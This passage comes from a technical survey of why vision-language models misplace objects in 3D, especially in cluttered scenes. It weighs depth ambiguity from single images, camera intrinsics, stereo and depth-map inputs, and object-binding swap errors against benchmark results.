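No study seems to have measured how a current VLM's coordinate error in metres changes with object count while everything else is held fixed. Adding objects has only slight effects on measurement and relation questions, which makes a sharp rise in coordinate error less plausible. It doesn't rule one out, because neither kind of question requires the model to give an object's position.

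Some studies come close to measuring the effect of adding objects. Hodan and colleagues report median distance errors of 5.7 cm for Gemini 4 Carbon, 10.8 cm for Claude Opus 5.5 and 14.9 cm for GPT-6 Astra, but they break the results down by targets, visibility and size. *SpatialScout-V2* (2026) lets models explore real scenes by taking pictures and turning the camera before they give 3D boxes. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest mean IoU, at 22.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 15.5%. Two thirds of Claude's boxes overlapped their target at least slightly, but only 18% had an IoU above 0.5. These figures pool all the targets, and IoU has the problem with small objects described earlier.

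The protocol in *Words into World* (2025) rightly calls for position errors in centimetres, reported separately for tidy and cluttered scenes. However, it tests an augmented-reality headset assistant that gets positions from depth measurements, so the results would be weak evidence of how accurately a VLM writes coordinates itself. The protocol also labels scenes "tidy" or "cluttered" instead of counting their objects. Its scoring rule pairs each true object with the nearest prediction of the same category, which in a cluttered scene can make a system look more accurate than it is.

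Existing scene generators like the one in *InfiniBench* can be used to test whether crowding itself increases position error. They place every object, so the true coordinates are known, and they can add irrelevant objects without changing the others. A researcher could fix the camera and two target objects, add 5, 20 and then 50 objects that don't block the view, and ask for the same two positions each time. Matching predictions to objects by name would keep a swap from counting as correct, and missed objects would need to be counted separately. The test would then need to be repeated with the same number of look-alikes in place of the unrelated objects, and again with a request for every object in the scene. If the error grew only with the look-alikes, crowding itself would not be the cause.

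## First explanation: one picture does not fix distance

A photograph records the direction of each object but not how far away it is. Every point along a line of sight maps to the same pixel, so a small mug near the camera and a large one farther away can produce the same image. According to this explanation, a VLM usually finds the right object but has to estimate its distance from the typical size of that kind of object.

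### Near and small, or far and large

The pinhole relation gives an object's height in the image as h = f·H/Z, where f is the focal length, H is the object's real height and Z is its depth from the camera. Doubling both H and Z leaves h unchanged. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence*, call this the size-depth ambiguity (MLLM is another name for a VLM). It applies to whole scenes too. If every length in a room, including the distance to the camera, shrank to a twentieth, the outlines in the photograph would stay the same, which is why a good doll's house can look like a real one in a picture.

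To estimate a single distance, a model needs an expected size for the object. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and a mug is 50 pixels tall in the image. If the expected height is 10 cm, the depth is 1,000 × 0.10 / 50 = 2.0 m. If it is 12 cm, the depth is 2.4 m. Both heights are common for mugs, and expecting 12 cm when the mug is 10 cm tall gives a 20% error in depth.

That depth error shifts the predicted position much more than a small pointing error does. For the mug at (0.40, 0.10, 2.00), a predicted depth of 2.40 m gives a coordinate error of 0.41 m, whereas misplacing the mug by 5 pixels in the image gives an error of only 1 cm. The model would have to point about 200 pixels away from the mug to produce as large an error as the 20% depth error does.

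A second ambiguity comes from the focal length, f. An object can look just as tall from farther away through a longer lens, so a model that isn't given f has to assume a value, probably one typical of its training photographs. If the true f is 1,200 and the model assumes 1,000, it will place a mug that is 2.4 m away at 2.0 m, even if its estimate of the mug's size is exact. Supplying the camera intrinsics removes this ambiguity but not the one between size and depth.

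### Right direction, wrong distance

The most direct test of this explanation is *BOP-Refer*, a benchmark that Hodan and colleagues published in November 2026. It supplies the camera intrinsics for the 3D task and scores models on the same images and queries in both 2D and 3D. The images come from nine existing datasets, six of everyday objects and three of industrial parts. Each object has an accurate 3D model and an annotated pose, so the true boxes are computed from geometry rather than judged by eye from a photograph.

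GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 21,190 candidate queries for the test set, phrases such as "the biggest mug". Claude Opus 4.7 checked each one against 14 criteria and rejected 38% of them, mostly because the phrase matched several objects or relied on an unclear landmark. Twenty-five people went through the remaining queries and rewrote or discarded the bad ones. The final set has 1,400 queries, one per image. Hodan and colleagues ran 17 VLMs on it three times each, without training any of them on the benchmark. Twelve of the models were proprietary and five had open weights.

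Gemini 4 Carbon came first in both tasks, with an average precision of 72.6% in 2D and 12.4% in 3D. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.0% in 2D and 5.3% in 3D. Scores were much lower in 3D even though that test was more lenient, with overlap thresholds starting at 0.05 instead of 0.50. The low 3D scores are not limited to models that write coordinates as text. WildDet3D, Boxer and SAM 3D, three specialist 3D systems that don't write coordinates as text, all scored below 5% when given the true 2D box of every target but no depth sensor.

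Hodan and colleagues then split the error for single-object queries into direction, distance and size. The last two rows of the table cover all queries.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median direction error | 0.6° | 0.6° | 0.5° |
| Median distance error | 7.1% | 13.6% | 18.3% |
| Median size error | 7.0% | 11.1% | 14.7% |
| Targets that no 2D box overlaps | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
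| Targets that no 3D box overlaps | 35.1% | 52.3% | 62.0% |

The median object in the test set is about the size of an 8 cm cube, and the median distance is 78 cm. At that range, a 0.6° error is 8 mm sideways, while the distance errors are 6 to 14 cm. A box of the right size and orientation must lie within 4.9 cm of the cube's true position to reach an IoU of 0.25, which allows a distance error of 6.3%. Only 45% of Gemini 4 Carbon's predictions were that close, compared with 26% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 20% of GPT-6 Astra's. An IoU of 0.5 allows a distance error of at most 3.5%, and 11% to 29% of predictions were within that limit.

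Errors in distance and size were also correlated, with coefficients between 0.58 and 0.77. The size-depth ambiguity should produce this pattern, because a model that overestimates an object's size will place it farther away. If the boxes matched the pixels exactly, the correlation would be close to 1, so the models must also be making other mistakes.

Picking the wrong object was rare by comparison. Hodan and colleagues projected each predicted 3D box back into the image and found that the box clearly surrounded a different object in 1.6% to 2.5% of queries.

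### Telling the models the distance

Hodan and colleagues next gave three models one extra piece of true information at a time. The table shows average precision based on normalized corner distance, which gives partial credit for near misses.

| Information in the prompt | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, query and intrinsics | 60.3 | 46.5 | 39.4 |
| The same without intrinsics | 48.6 | 35.4 | 34.5 |
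| The same plus the true 2D box | 63.4 | 48.6 | 43.1 |
| The same plus the true distance | 87.5 | 87.5 | 90.6 |

Giving the models the true 2D box barely helped, because they could already locate the targets in the image. Giving them each target's distance from the camera raised their scores by 27 to 51 points. It also removed the differences between the models, and GPT-6 Astra went from last to first. Astra's lower score on the ordinary test therefore came mostly from misjudging distance.

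Distance is only part of the problem, though. Giving the three models the true distance raised their results on the stricter box-overlap score from 12.4%, 5.3% and 3.0% to 58.7%, 49.5% and 60.1%. The remaining gap comes from the boxes' size and orientation, which the models still had to estimate.

### Is the distance missing from the picture?

The experiment shows that the models lack distance information. The picture might not contain it, or the models might fail to use it. WildDet3D and Boxer can help separate these explanations because both accept a depth map, an image that gives the distance at every pixel. Hodan and colleagues tested both systems with no depth map, with one that a specialist model estimated from the same photograph, and with one from a depth sensor. They gave both systems the true 2D boxes and used the six datasets that come with sensor depth.

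Boxer's corner-distance score was 22.4% without depth, about 30% with estimated depth and 79.6% with sensor depth. WildDet3D's scores under the same conditions were 11.6%, about 19% and 33.2%. Depth estimated from a photograph can't add information that the photograph lacks, so Boxer's gain of almost 50 points from estimated to sensor depth shows how much a measurement adds to what good current estimators can get from one image. This is the best evidence that one picture does not fix distance.

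The strongest evidence on the other side is how fast the models have improved on the same pictures.

| | 2D score, older to newer | 3D corner-distance score, older to newer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.0 to 72.6 | 24.6 to 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra | 4.6 to 65.5 | 24.5 to 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.3 to 69.0 | 18.4 to 46.5 |

The GPT and Claude models also became far better at locating objects in the image, which may account for part of their gains in 3D. Better 2D localization can't be the main reason for Gemini's gains, because its 2D score rose by 11.6 points while its 3D score more than doubled. Much of the older model's error came from using the picture poorly.

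Hodan and colleagues accept this, but hypothesize that knowledge of typical object sizes and scene layouts can resolve most of the ambiguity. They note that models trained on driving scenes, or on the mixed collection Omni3D, reach high accuracy on those benchmarks. *DepthLM* similarly argues that specialist vision models beat people at estimating depth in metres, that GPT-5 struggles with the task, and that an ordinary VLM can match the specialists after fine-tuning. But specialist models don't always do better. When Hodan and colleagues combined Gemini 4 Carbon's 2D boxes with outlines from one specialist model and depth from another, the result scored 45.7%, compared with 60.3% for the boxes Gemini wrote itself.

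Relying on expected sizes also causes predictable errors. On HOPEv2, one of the nine datasets, which consists of toy groceries, all three leading models overestimated distances, by medians of 7%, 18% and 35%. A model that takes a toy carton for a full-sized one will place it too far away. On IPD, a dataset of industrial parts, all three underestimated distances by 16% to 19%. The models come from three companies but erred in the same direction on the same images, which suggests that the objects caused the errors, not a quirk of one model.

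### Does crowding make distance harder to judge?

A crowded scene could make depth errors worse because its objects may appear smaller in the image. Depth follows from the ratio H/h, so its error depends on the relative error in the object's pixel height. If a model measures the 50-pixel mug as 45 pixels tall, it gets a depth of 2.22 m instead of 2 m, an error of 11%. If the photographer steps back to 4 m to fit 30 objects into the frame, the mug is 25 pixels tall, which is less than one visual token in Qwen3-VL. The same 5-pixel mistake then gives a depth of 5 m, an error of 1 m compared with 22 cm before.

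Hidden edges could have the same effect. If a cereal box covers the lower half of the mug and the model treats the visible half as the whole object, it will estimate twice the true distance. But the models seem to handle this, since visibility made no consistent difference to the 3D scores in *BOP-Refer*, as the previous section described.

The main objection to this explanation is that one picture doesn't fix the distance of even a single mug on an empty table. The ambiguity therefore explains why errors are large much better than it explains why they would grow as objects are added. The example of stepping back to 4 m doesn't answer the objection, because a lone mug photographed from 4 m would have the same 1 m error. The error in that example comes from the camera's distance, so a test that held the distance fixed would show no effect of object count.

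Extra objects may even help. All the objects in a photograph share one camera and one scale, so each familiar object gives a clue to the distance of the others. *UniMetric* (Li, 2026) uses this idea. It starts from a 3D reconstruction with correct proportions but unknown units. A VLM gives a range of plausible heights for each familiar object, and dividing that range by the object's height in the reconstruction gives a range for the scale. The method then looks for a scale that fits every range, or the best compromise if none does.

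For example, a reconstruction of a kitchen might show a mug 1 unit tall. Mugs are usually 8 to 12 cm tall, so one unit is between 8 and 12 cm, an uncertainty of 20% either way. A wine bottle in the same scene is 3 units tall, and wine bottles are usually 29 to 33 cm, so a unit is between 9.7 and 11 cm. The table is 7.4 units high, and tables are usually 70 to 76 cm, which gives 9.5 to 10.3 cm. Only scales from 9.7 to 10.3 cm per unit fit all three objects, which reduces the uncertainty to about 3% either way.

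Li applied the method to nine reconstruction models and reduced their average relative depth error by 54.2%, without extra sensors or training. In controlled tests, combining several objects gave a more accurate scale when their relative heights were exact, but small and half-hidden objects in a dense scene are hard to measure. The gain would also shrink if the size guesses were all wrong in the same direction, as they might be for a table of toy groceries.

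Li's program combines the clues, however, and a VLM that writes one box after another may not. Some evidence suggests that VLMs can use such clues. Hodan and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, Q-Spatial Bench, on which reference objects of known size helped VLMs estimate distances. They recommend training models to infer scale from nearby objects. If models learned to do this well, position errors could fall as familiar objects were added to a scene.

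Missing distance information therefore accounts for most of the error in the strongest models, but it gives little reason to expect the error to rise sharply with the number of objects. One could check this by multiplying all the predicted positions in a photograph by a single factor. If one wrong scale is the problem, this should remove most of the error, and work equally well for 5 objects and for 50. Any error that remains after rescaling and grows with the number of objects must have another cause.

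### Camera intrinsics as an input

The easiest remedy is to include the camera's intrinsics in the prompt. In Hodan and colleagues' test, leaving them out lowered the three leading models' scores by between 5 and 12 points.

Models trained on one kind of camera can fail badly on another. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, to detect objects in ScanNet, a set of indoor scans, and then resized the test images. Resizing an image by a factor s also multiplies its focal length by s, so a model that assumes the old focal length will estimate a depth of Z/s instead of the true depth Z. At a factor of 0.8, such a model should place an object 2 m away at 2.5 m. The model's F1 score fell from 45.7 to 24.3 at 0.8 and to 31.6 when the images were enlarged by a factor of 1.2, and its predicted positions shifted systematically.

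Zhang and colleagues also found that adding five more datasets to the training lowered the original score from 45.7 to 35.4, which they attribute to conflicting focal lengths. They may be right, but a second model, VG-LLM, fell only from 46.5 to 46.0 in the same comparison, so mixing cameras doesn't always do this much harm.

Their own system changes the model in three ways. It adds to each visual token the direction of the line of sight through that part of the image, (u − cx)/f and (v − cy)/f, along with the focal length itself. To simulate varied cameras, it randomly rescales and shifts the training images and updates the intrinsics to match. It also adds 3D points that UniDepth v2, a specialist depth model, estimates from the photograph. On enlarged test images, the starting model had an F1 score of 39.1. The line-of-sight signal alone raised this to 41.2, the varied cameras alone to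 42.0 and the estimated points alone to 43.1. All three together reached 52.1. The line-of-sight signal and estimated points without the varied cameras reached only 44.3, probably because a model learns to ignore a focal length that hardly changes during training.

A simpler fix is to make every photograph look as if the same camera took it. *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) resizes each image by 1,000/f, where f is the focal length in pixels, so a photograph with a focal length of 500 pixels doubles in width and height. A mug 2 m away then covers the same number of pixels whatever the lens. *VLM3* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a common focal length as one of its main methods for teaching an ordinary VLM to work in 3D.

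Knowing the camera helped Cheng and colleagues' system only slightly. Mean average precision rose from 30.95 to 31.64 on indoor photographs from the SUN-RGBD dataset and from 14.35 to 14.75 on street scenes from KITTI. Zhang and colleagues saw much larger effects, but they tested on altered cameras, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained and tested on the same collection of datasets. So knowing the camera matters most when it differs from those used in training. Camera information can't supply the missing size, and the leading models in *BOP-Refer* misjudged distance by 7% to 18% even with the exact intrinsics in the prompt.

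### Two cameras

Stereo removes the need to guess sizes. Two cameras side by side see the same object at slightly different image positions, and the shift between them, the disparity d, depends only on the depth, the focal length and the distance B between the cameras:

Z = f · B / d

With f = 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 cm apart, an object 2 m away shifts by 60 pixels between the two images. If the model misjudges the shift by one pixel, the depth is wrong by about 3 cm, compared with 40 cm for the wrongly sized mug. At 4 m, the same mistake makes the depth wrong by 14 cm, so objects would still be harder to place in a crowded hall than on a crowded table.

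In *StereoVLM*, Xu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM on such image pairs. The model learned first to match points between the two views and estimate the disparity, then to convert disparity to metres using the calibration, and finally to answer questions about objects. Training on disparity carried over to unfamiliar places much better than training directly on depth. A likely reason is that disparity is visible in the images, while the corresponding depth changes with the spacing of the cameras.

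StereoVLM's depth accuracy was 95.17% on a benchmark that Xu introduced with it. This metric, δ₁, is normally the share of estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, so any estimate from 1.6 to 2.5 m counts as correct for an object at 2 m. An error at the edge of that range is far too large for picking up a mug. More usefully, interventions on the input showed that the model's performance depended on valid geometry between the two views, not just on the extra visual tokens or knowledge of typical objects. The staged training also raised scores on five other spatial benchmarks by an average of 3.54 points and success in simulated robot tasks by 4.3 percentage points.

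Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *StereoVLA*, gave stereo images to a model that controls a robot and reported a 33.4% improvement in real-world experiments over models with other kinds of input. Success at a robot task is only indirect evidence that a model's coordinates are accurate, but many people want coordinates for such tasks. However, stereo needs a second calibrated camera and can't help with photographs that already exist.

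### Depth maps and dense training points

A depth sensor measures distance directly, while stereo has to calculate it. In Hodan and colleagues' test, Boxer reached an overlap score of 42.8% with sensor depth, against at most 4.1% without it. WildDet3D gained much less from the same sensor data, so the benefit also depends on how well a system uses the depth map. The map gives only the distance to the visible surface. The centre of an 8 cm cube facing the camera is 4 cm farther away, and the model must still infer this from the object's shape.

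*SD-VLM* (2025) feeds depth maps to a VLM through a depth positional encoding, which marks how far away each part of the image is, much as ordinary positional encodings mark where each part lies. The system beat GPT-4o by 26.91% and InternVL3-78B by 25.56% on MSMU-Bench, a test of measuring sizes and distances. Some of that lead may come from its training data, because the same project built a large dataset of spatial measurements to train it, while the other two are general-purpose models.

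Depth maps can also help when used only in training. Labelled 3D boxes are scarce, but almost any depth map yields thousands of points with known positions. Cheng and colleagues pick about 100 surface points at random in each image and train the model to give the 3D coordinates of each one. They used 272,000 of these examples alongside 780,000 for detecting objects. When they gave the model true 2D boxes and scored only its 3D predictions, accuracy on SUN-RGBD rose steadily as they added point data. This training gives the model better expectations about how far away things are but, unlike stereo, adds no information to the picture, so it should work best in scenes like those in training.

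The system's results are consistent with that limit. On SUN-RGBD it reached a mean average precision of 31.6%, compared with 17.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.0% for DetAny3D, a specialist detector. On KITTI's street scenes, for which the training collection has far fewer examples, it scored 14.8%, compared with 31.6% for DetAny3D.

The largest gain in Cheng and colleagues' tests came from having the model mark each object with a 2D box before predicting the 3D one. This change, which was unrelated to depth, raised the SUN-RGBD score from 20.3% to 29.9%. This seems to contradict Hodan and colleagues, who saw almost no benefit from true 2D boxes and no notable benefit from prompts that asked for 2D positions first. But the models and tasks differ. The leading models in *BOP-Refer* almost never miss the object that a phrase describes. Cheng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model has to detect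 every object in the picture, and separating one object from the next is still a large part of the difficulty for a model like that.

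## Second explanation: the model mixes up objects

According to this explanation, a VLM may locate everything on a table fairly well and then write some of the positions next to the wrong names. If errors grow with the number of objects, mix-ups like these would account for the increase, but missing distance information doesn't clearly do so.

Suppose a picture shows a red cube on the left and a blue sphere on the right. A picture of a red sphere on the left and a blue cube on the right has the same six properties (red, blue, cube, sphere, left and right), so a list of properties isn't enough to tell the two scenes apart. Binding means keeping track of which properties, including position, belong to which object.

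Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, propose a way to measure it. Let F be the features in a scene, O the objects that are present, and Z the model's internal activations. One version of their measure is

I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F)

where H is uncertainty in bits. If the features are red, blue, cube and sphere, and there are two objects, the scene holds either a red cube and a blue sphere or a blue cube and a red sphere. That is one bit of uncertainty, and a model that binds perfectly removes it. With ten different objects and ten known positions, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them, or 22 bits. The number of possible mix-ups therefore grows much faster than the number of objects, although this doesn't mean that models make them at that rate.

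### Why similar objects interfere

People make binding errors too. Someone who glimpses a green square and a red circle may report a red square, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction. People avoid such errors by attending to one object at a time. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that VLMs process all the visual tokens in parallel, with no step that selects one location. The paper suggests that VLMs may make the same kind of error as a result.

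A model risks mixing up objects when it reuses the same internal codes for different ones. With ten colours and ten shapes, a system would need 100 codes to have one for every combination, but only 20 to have one for each colour and each shape. The second scheme can also represent new combinations. But when several objects are in view, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, the codes for red, blue, cube and sphere are all active together, and they don't show which colour belongs to which shape.

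Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested which scheme Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses. They showed the model single letters in four colours and compared its activations for each combination of letter and colour. The pattern of similarities correlated more strongly with the shared-code scheme (0.93) than with the separate-code scheme (0.63). When they asked the model to find one letter among many, it attended mainly to letters that shared the target's colour or shape. Objects that resemble the target should therefore cause more errors than other clutter.

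The image tokens hold binding information almost perfectly in the vision encoders that Huang and colleagues tested, while in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) trace binding errors to failures of an internal indexing scheme based on position.

### The 2024 binding study

The idea that binding limits VLMs comes mainly from *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* by Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024). They showed GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pictures of coloured shapes and asked for a structured list of the objects. The flat pictures contained 10 to 15 objects, and the rendered 3D scenes contained 8 to 12.

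Campbell and colleagues also varied the number of feature triplets. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. Errors increased with both the number of triplets and the number of objects.

The effects of object count and triplets are hard to separate in ordinary scenes, because the number of triplets rises quickly as objects are added. If each object's colour and shape are chosen at random from 15 colours and 15 shapes, a scene with 10 objects has about 3 triplets on average, and one with 20 has about 30.

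The study's visual search test separates them better, because adding objects reduced accuracy only when they resembled the target. When the target was the only object of its colour, all four models found it every time, with 4 to 50 other objects in the picture. When only a combination of colour and shape identified it, such as a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with 5 objects and fell substantially as more were added.

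The description score counts wrong colours and shapes, not position errors in metres, so a model could get a perfect score by listing every object correctly without knowing where any of them is. The study supports the claim that similar-looking objects cause mix-ups, but extending that finding from colours to positions is an inference.

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, repeated the description test with up to 20 objects. Their score adds one point for an object with either its colour or its shape wrong and two for an object the model misses completely. GPT-4o's errors in 3D scenes rose from 4.1 points with 10 objects to 12.4 with 20, or from 0.41 to 0.62 per object. The larger scenes also had more triplets, up to 70 compared with 20, so the increase can't be attributed to object count alone. On flat pictures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors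 fell from 4.7 points with 10 objects to 1.5 with 20.

### Do newer models still do this?

Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, came closest to measuring binding errors as distances. They hid a digit 2 among up to 99 copies of the digit 5, or the reverse, and asked for the target's coordinates in the image. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet located the target precisely when it had its own colour. When they had to find it by shape, or by shape and colour together, the error grew with the number of digits. The binding explanation predicts this pattern, but the study measured error in pixels on a flat image and tested models from 2024.

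Newer models do much better on this kind of search. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked six model set-ups whether a picture contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50% and o4-mini 54%, about the same as guessing, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored 98%. When asked to count one to four Ts among up to 32 letters, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3%.

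When the target was present, GPT-5.5 used about five more reasoning tokens for each extra letter, which suggests it checked the letters one by one. It used almost no extra tokens per letter when colour alone identified the target. Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered with about five tokens in all, so a model can get these displays right without a long written search.

Wick's result weakens the binding explanation for the leading models but doesn't refute it. Answering yes or no about one letter requires much less binding than matching thirty names with thirty positions, and no one seems to have repeated the scene-description test on models from 2026.

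### What swaps would do to the error in metres

The following illustration uses invented error rates. Objects lie at random on a 1 m square table, and a model places each correctly bound object 5 cm from its true centre. If the model gives an object another object's position, the error is the distance between two random points on the table, which averages about 52 cm. With a share s of objects swapped, the mean error in centimetres is

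mean error = (1 − s) · 5 + s · 52

If 2% of the objects are swapped, the mean error is about 6 cm. If adding objects raises that share to 20%, the mean error rises to about 14 cm, although the model measures positions as precisely as before.

The median error stays at 5 cm in both cases because most objects are still correctly bound. When a fifth of the objects are swapped, about 16% of the errors exceed 30 cm. If the model had instead become less precise for every object, with errors spread in the usual bell shape across the table, the same mean of 14 cm would come with a median of about 13 cm, and only about 3% of errors would exceed 30 cm. The binding explanation therefore predicts a few very large errors rather than the many moderate ones expected from a general loss of precision.

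Testing this explanation requires the predicted and true positions of every object in each scene, not just an average. *A flexible Bayesian non-parametric mixture model reveals multiple dependencies of swap errors* (2025) describes a standard model from research on human memory that divides answers into three groups: those scattered around the right value, those scattered around the values of other items, and random guesses. Applied to coordinates, it would estimate the share of predictions in each group for scenes with 5, 20 and 50 objects. If the vision-language model is mixing up objects, the share scattered around other objects' positions should grow with the number of objects, while the amount of scatter stays the same.

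In dense scenes, mix-ups are hard to tell apart from imprecise predictions. With 30 objects on the table, a random point is on average about 9 cm from the nearest object, so an imprecise prediction will often land close to another object by chance. Two checks would help. First, if the model predicts the bowl's position for the mug and the mug's position for the bowl, chance is an unlikely cause. Second, if the model is mixing up objects, the swaps should mostly involve objects that look alike. The scoring must also match predictions to objects by name, or the swaps won't show up.

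Even when a swap is confirmed, the model might have attached the wrong position to the right mug, or it might have chosen the wrong mug and reported that mug's position correctly. *Setting up for failure* (2025) notes that people's swap errors in memory tests come largely from selecting the wrong item when asked, not from storing items incorrectly.

In *BOP-Refer*, boxes around the wrong object were about as rare as swaps in the illustration's milder case. They can't explain the benchmark's median distance errors, because a few large mistakes barely change a median. The existing evidence is partial, however, because most of the benchmark's queries ask about one object, and swaps should be more likely in a long list of objects.

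Other tests find that models choose the wrong object more often when look-alikes are present. *SpatiaLab* (2026) describes a typical error, in which a model asked for the leftmost of three red cubes may choose the middle one. It also reports that models in cluttered scenes favour whichever candidate is large, bright or central. *GuideGround* (2026) counts how often systems that find objects in 3D scans choose the wrong object from the right category, and concludes that many of the remaining failures are of this kind.

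Similar-looking objects also affect robots. In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026), a robot had to put a "spoon with green handle" on a towel. Its success rate fell from 85% with no distractors to 57% with four, which the paper attributes to confusion with fully green objects. With four distractors, a version that treated objects with conflicting attributes as background succeeded 73% of the time.

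But a large error is not always a swap. *UHR-Micro* (2026), which tests 2D localization of tiny targets in aerial images, sorts each failure by where the predicted box landed. A large share of GPT-5.5's failed boxes landed on no labelled object.

### Relations between the wrong objects

A model can also mix up objects when it describes how they are arranged. *EmbodimentSemantic* (Jaber, Refinath and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on listing the spatial relations among seven objects on a simulated kitchen table, such as "the plate is left of the stove". Each ordered pair of objects has one correct relation, so there are 42 in the fixed camera's view. A listed relation counts as correct in the main score, F1, only if the relation, both objects and their order are right.

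| Model | Coverage of relation types | Exact relations (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.968 | 0.567 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.969 | 0.221 |
| MomaGraph-R1 | 0.947 | 0.102 |

Jaber and colleagues conclude that the models produce the right relation words but attach them to the wrong pairs of objects. That is a reasonable explanation for some errors, but the gap between the two columns exaggerates the problem. Coverage counts a true relation as found if its relation word appears anywhere in the answer, so a model could reach full coverage by using each of the eight relation words once.

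Exact scores also depend on the benchmark's conventions. Left, right, front and behind refer to the simulator's axes, not the camera's view, and each pair gets only the relation along the axis where the objects are farther apart. A model that correctly describes the picture can therefore be marked wrong. Most pairs have one of four horizontal relations, so listing all 42 pairs and guessing among those four would score about 0.25. Gemma scored 0.221, no better than guessing, which suggests that its answers reflected almost nothing of the layout. The benchmark always uses the same seven objects, so it can't show whether mix-ups become more common as objects are added.

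### Counting several kinds of object

To count triangles among squares, a model has to link a shape to each object before adding it to a total. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, gave eight VLMs pictures with one, two or three types of simple shape and asked for a separate count of each type. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 58% of the counts exactly right with one type, 54% with two and 30% with three. GPT-4o fell from 44% to 39% to 23%, while Gemma 3 27B scored poorly throughout, at 26%, 21% and 22%.

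These results are weaker evidence for binding errors than they look. Each type adds between 1 and 20 objects, so a picture contains about 10 objects on average with one type and about 32 with three. The fall could come from crowding alone. To separate crowding from binding errors, a test would have to keep the total number of objects fixed, for example by comparing 18 triangles with six each of triangles, squares and circles.

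Campbell and colleagues' counting test did hold the total constant, and it gave a different result. Models counted everything in the picture best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. This fits the idea that similar objects interfere with one another. Variety seems to help a model tell objects apart, even if sorting them into types is an extra burden.

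### The same object in two photographs

When a model is given several photographs of one scene, it must also recognize when two images show the same object. Otherwise, its list of coordinates could contain the same mug twice. In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking twelve VLMs how many objects of a given kind appeared across two views of a real scene.

Accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 81.5% when both views showed the same objects, and from 4.5% to 50.0% when each view contained at least one object that the other lacked. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 81.5% to 50.0%, and GPT-5.5 from 70.0% to 38.5%.

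Four open-weight models tested by Suhas and colleagues more often left out objects that only one view showed than counted shared objects twice. The researchers asked each model to count the objects in each view separately, then compared those counts with its answer for both views together. A model that counted shared objects twice would report the sum. In the harder cases, the joint answer matched the sum 4.5% to 18% of the time and the larger of the two counts 34% to 62% of the time.

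The harder questions also seem to have answers that are harder to guess. Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 70.0% to 34.0% between the two conditions with the images, and from 37.5% to 7.0% when Suhas and colleagues removed the images and left only the question. Part of the gap is therefore unrelated to recognizing objects across views.

### Lines drawn on the image

If the model mixes up objects because many compete at once, a simple remedy is to have it process a few at a time. Izadi and colleagues draw three evenly spaced horizontal lines across the image, number the four rows, and instruct the model to scan row by row. Each row contains fewer objects that the model could confuse with one another. Attention maps of Qwen2.5-VL showed that it focused on the matching row as it wrote each row number. When it got the same instruction without the lines, its attention was scattered.

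The table gives scores before and after the change. The counting and description tests used 10 to 20 objects, though the counting photographs could contain fewer. Counting and relations scores are percentages, where higher is better, while lower is better for description errors.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, flat shapes | 12.0 → 38.8 | 8.5 → 10.7 | 6.3 → 19.1 | 5.8 → 40.8 |
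| Counting, 3D scenes | 15.0 → 31.0 | 17.3 → 22.0 | 14.0 → 36.4 | 8.5 → 26.7 |
| Counting, photographs | 29.8 → 35.7 | 2.1 → 6.4 | 29.2 → 31.7 | 18.9 → 17.3 |
| Relations, flat shapes | 43.0 → 52.5 | 34.2 → 36.3 | 29.5 → 27.5 | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| Relations, 3D scenes | 64.0 → 68.5 | 72.5 → 76.5 | 55.0 → 58.5 | 78.0 → 82.5 |
| Relations, photographs | 69.4 → 77.4 | 37.4 → 46.2 | 58.7 → 66.8 | 80.1 → 77.0 |
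| Description errors, flat shapes | 1.94 → 1.62 | 3.01 → 2.20 | 3.65 → 4.39 | 8.12 → 7.39 |
| Description errors, 3D scenes | 7.91 → 7.98 | 9.45 → 8.39 | 9.78 → 10.84 | 11.76 → 10.84 |

The gains are largest for counting artificial shapes and mostly smaller for photographs. The two open-weight models had mixed results. Llama 4 Scout described scenes worse with the lines, and Qwen2.5-VL did slightly worse on both tasks with photographs.

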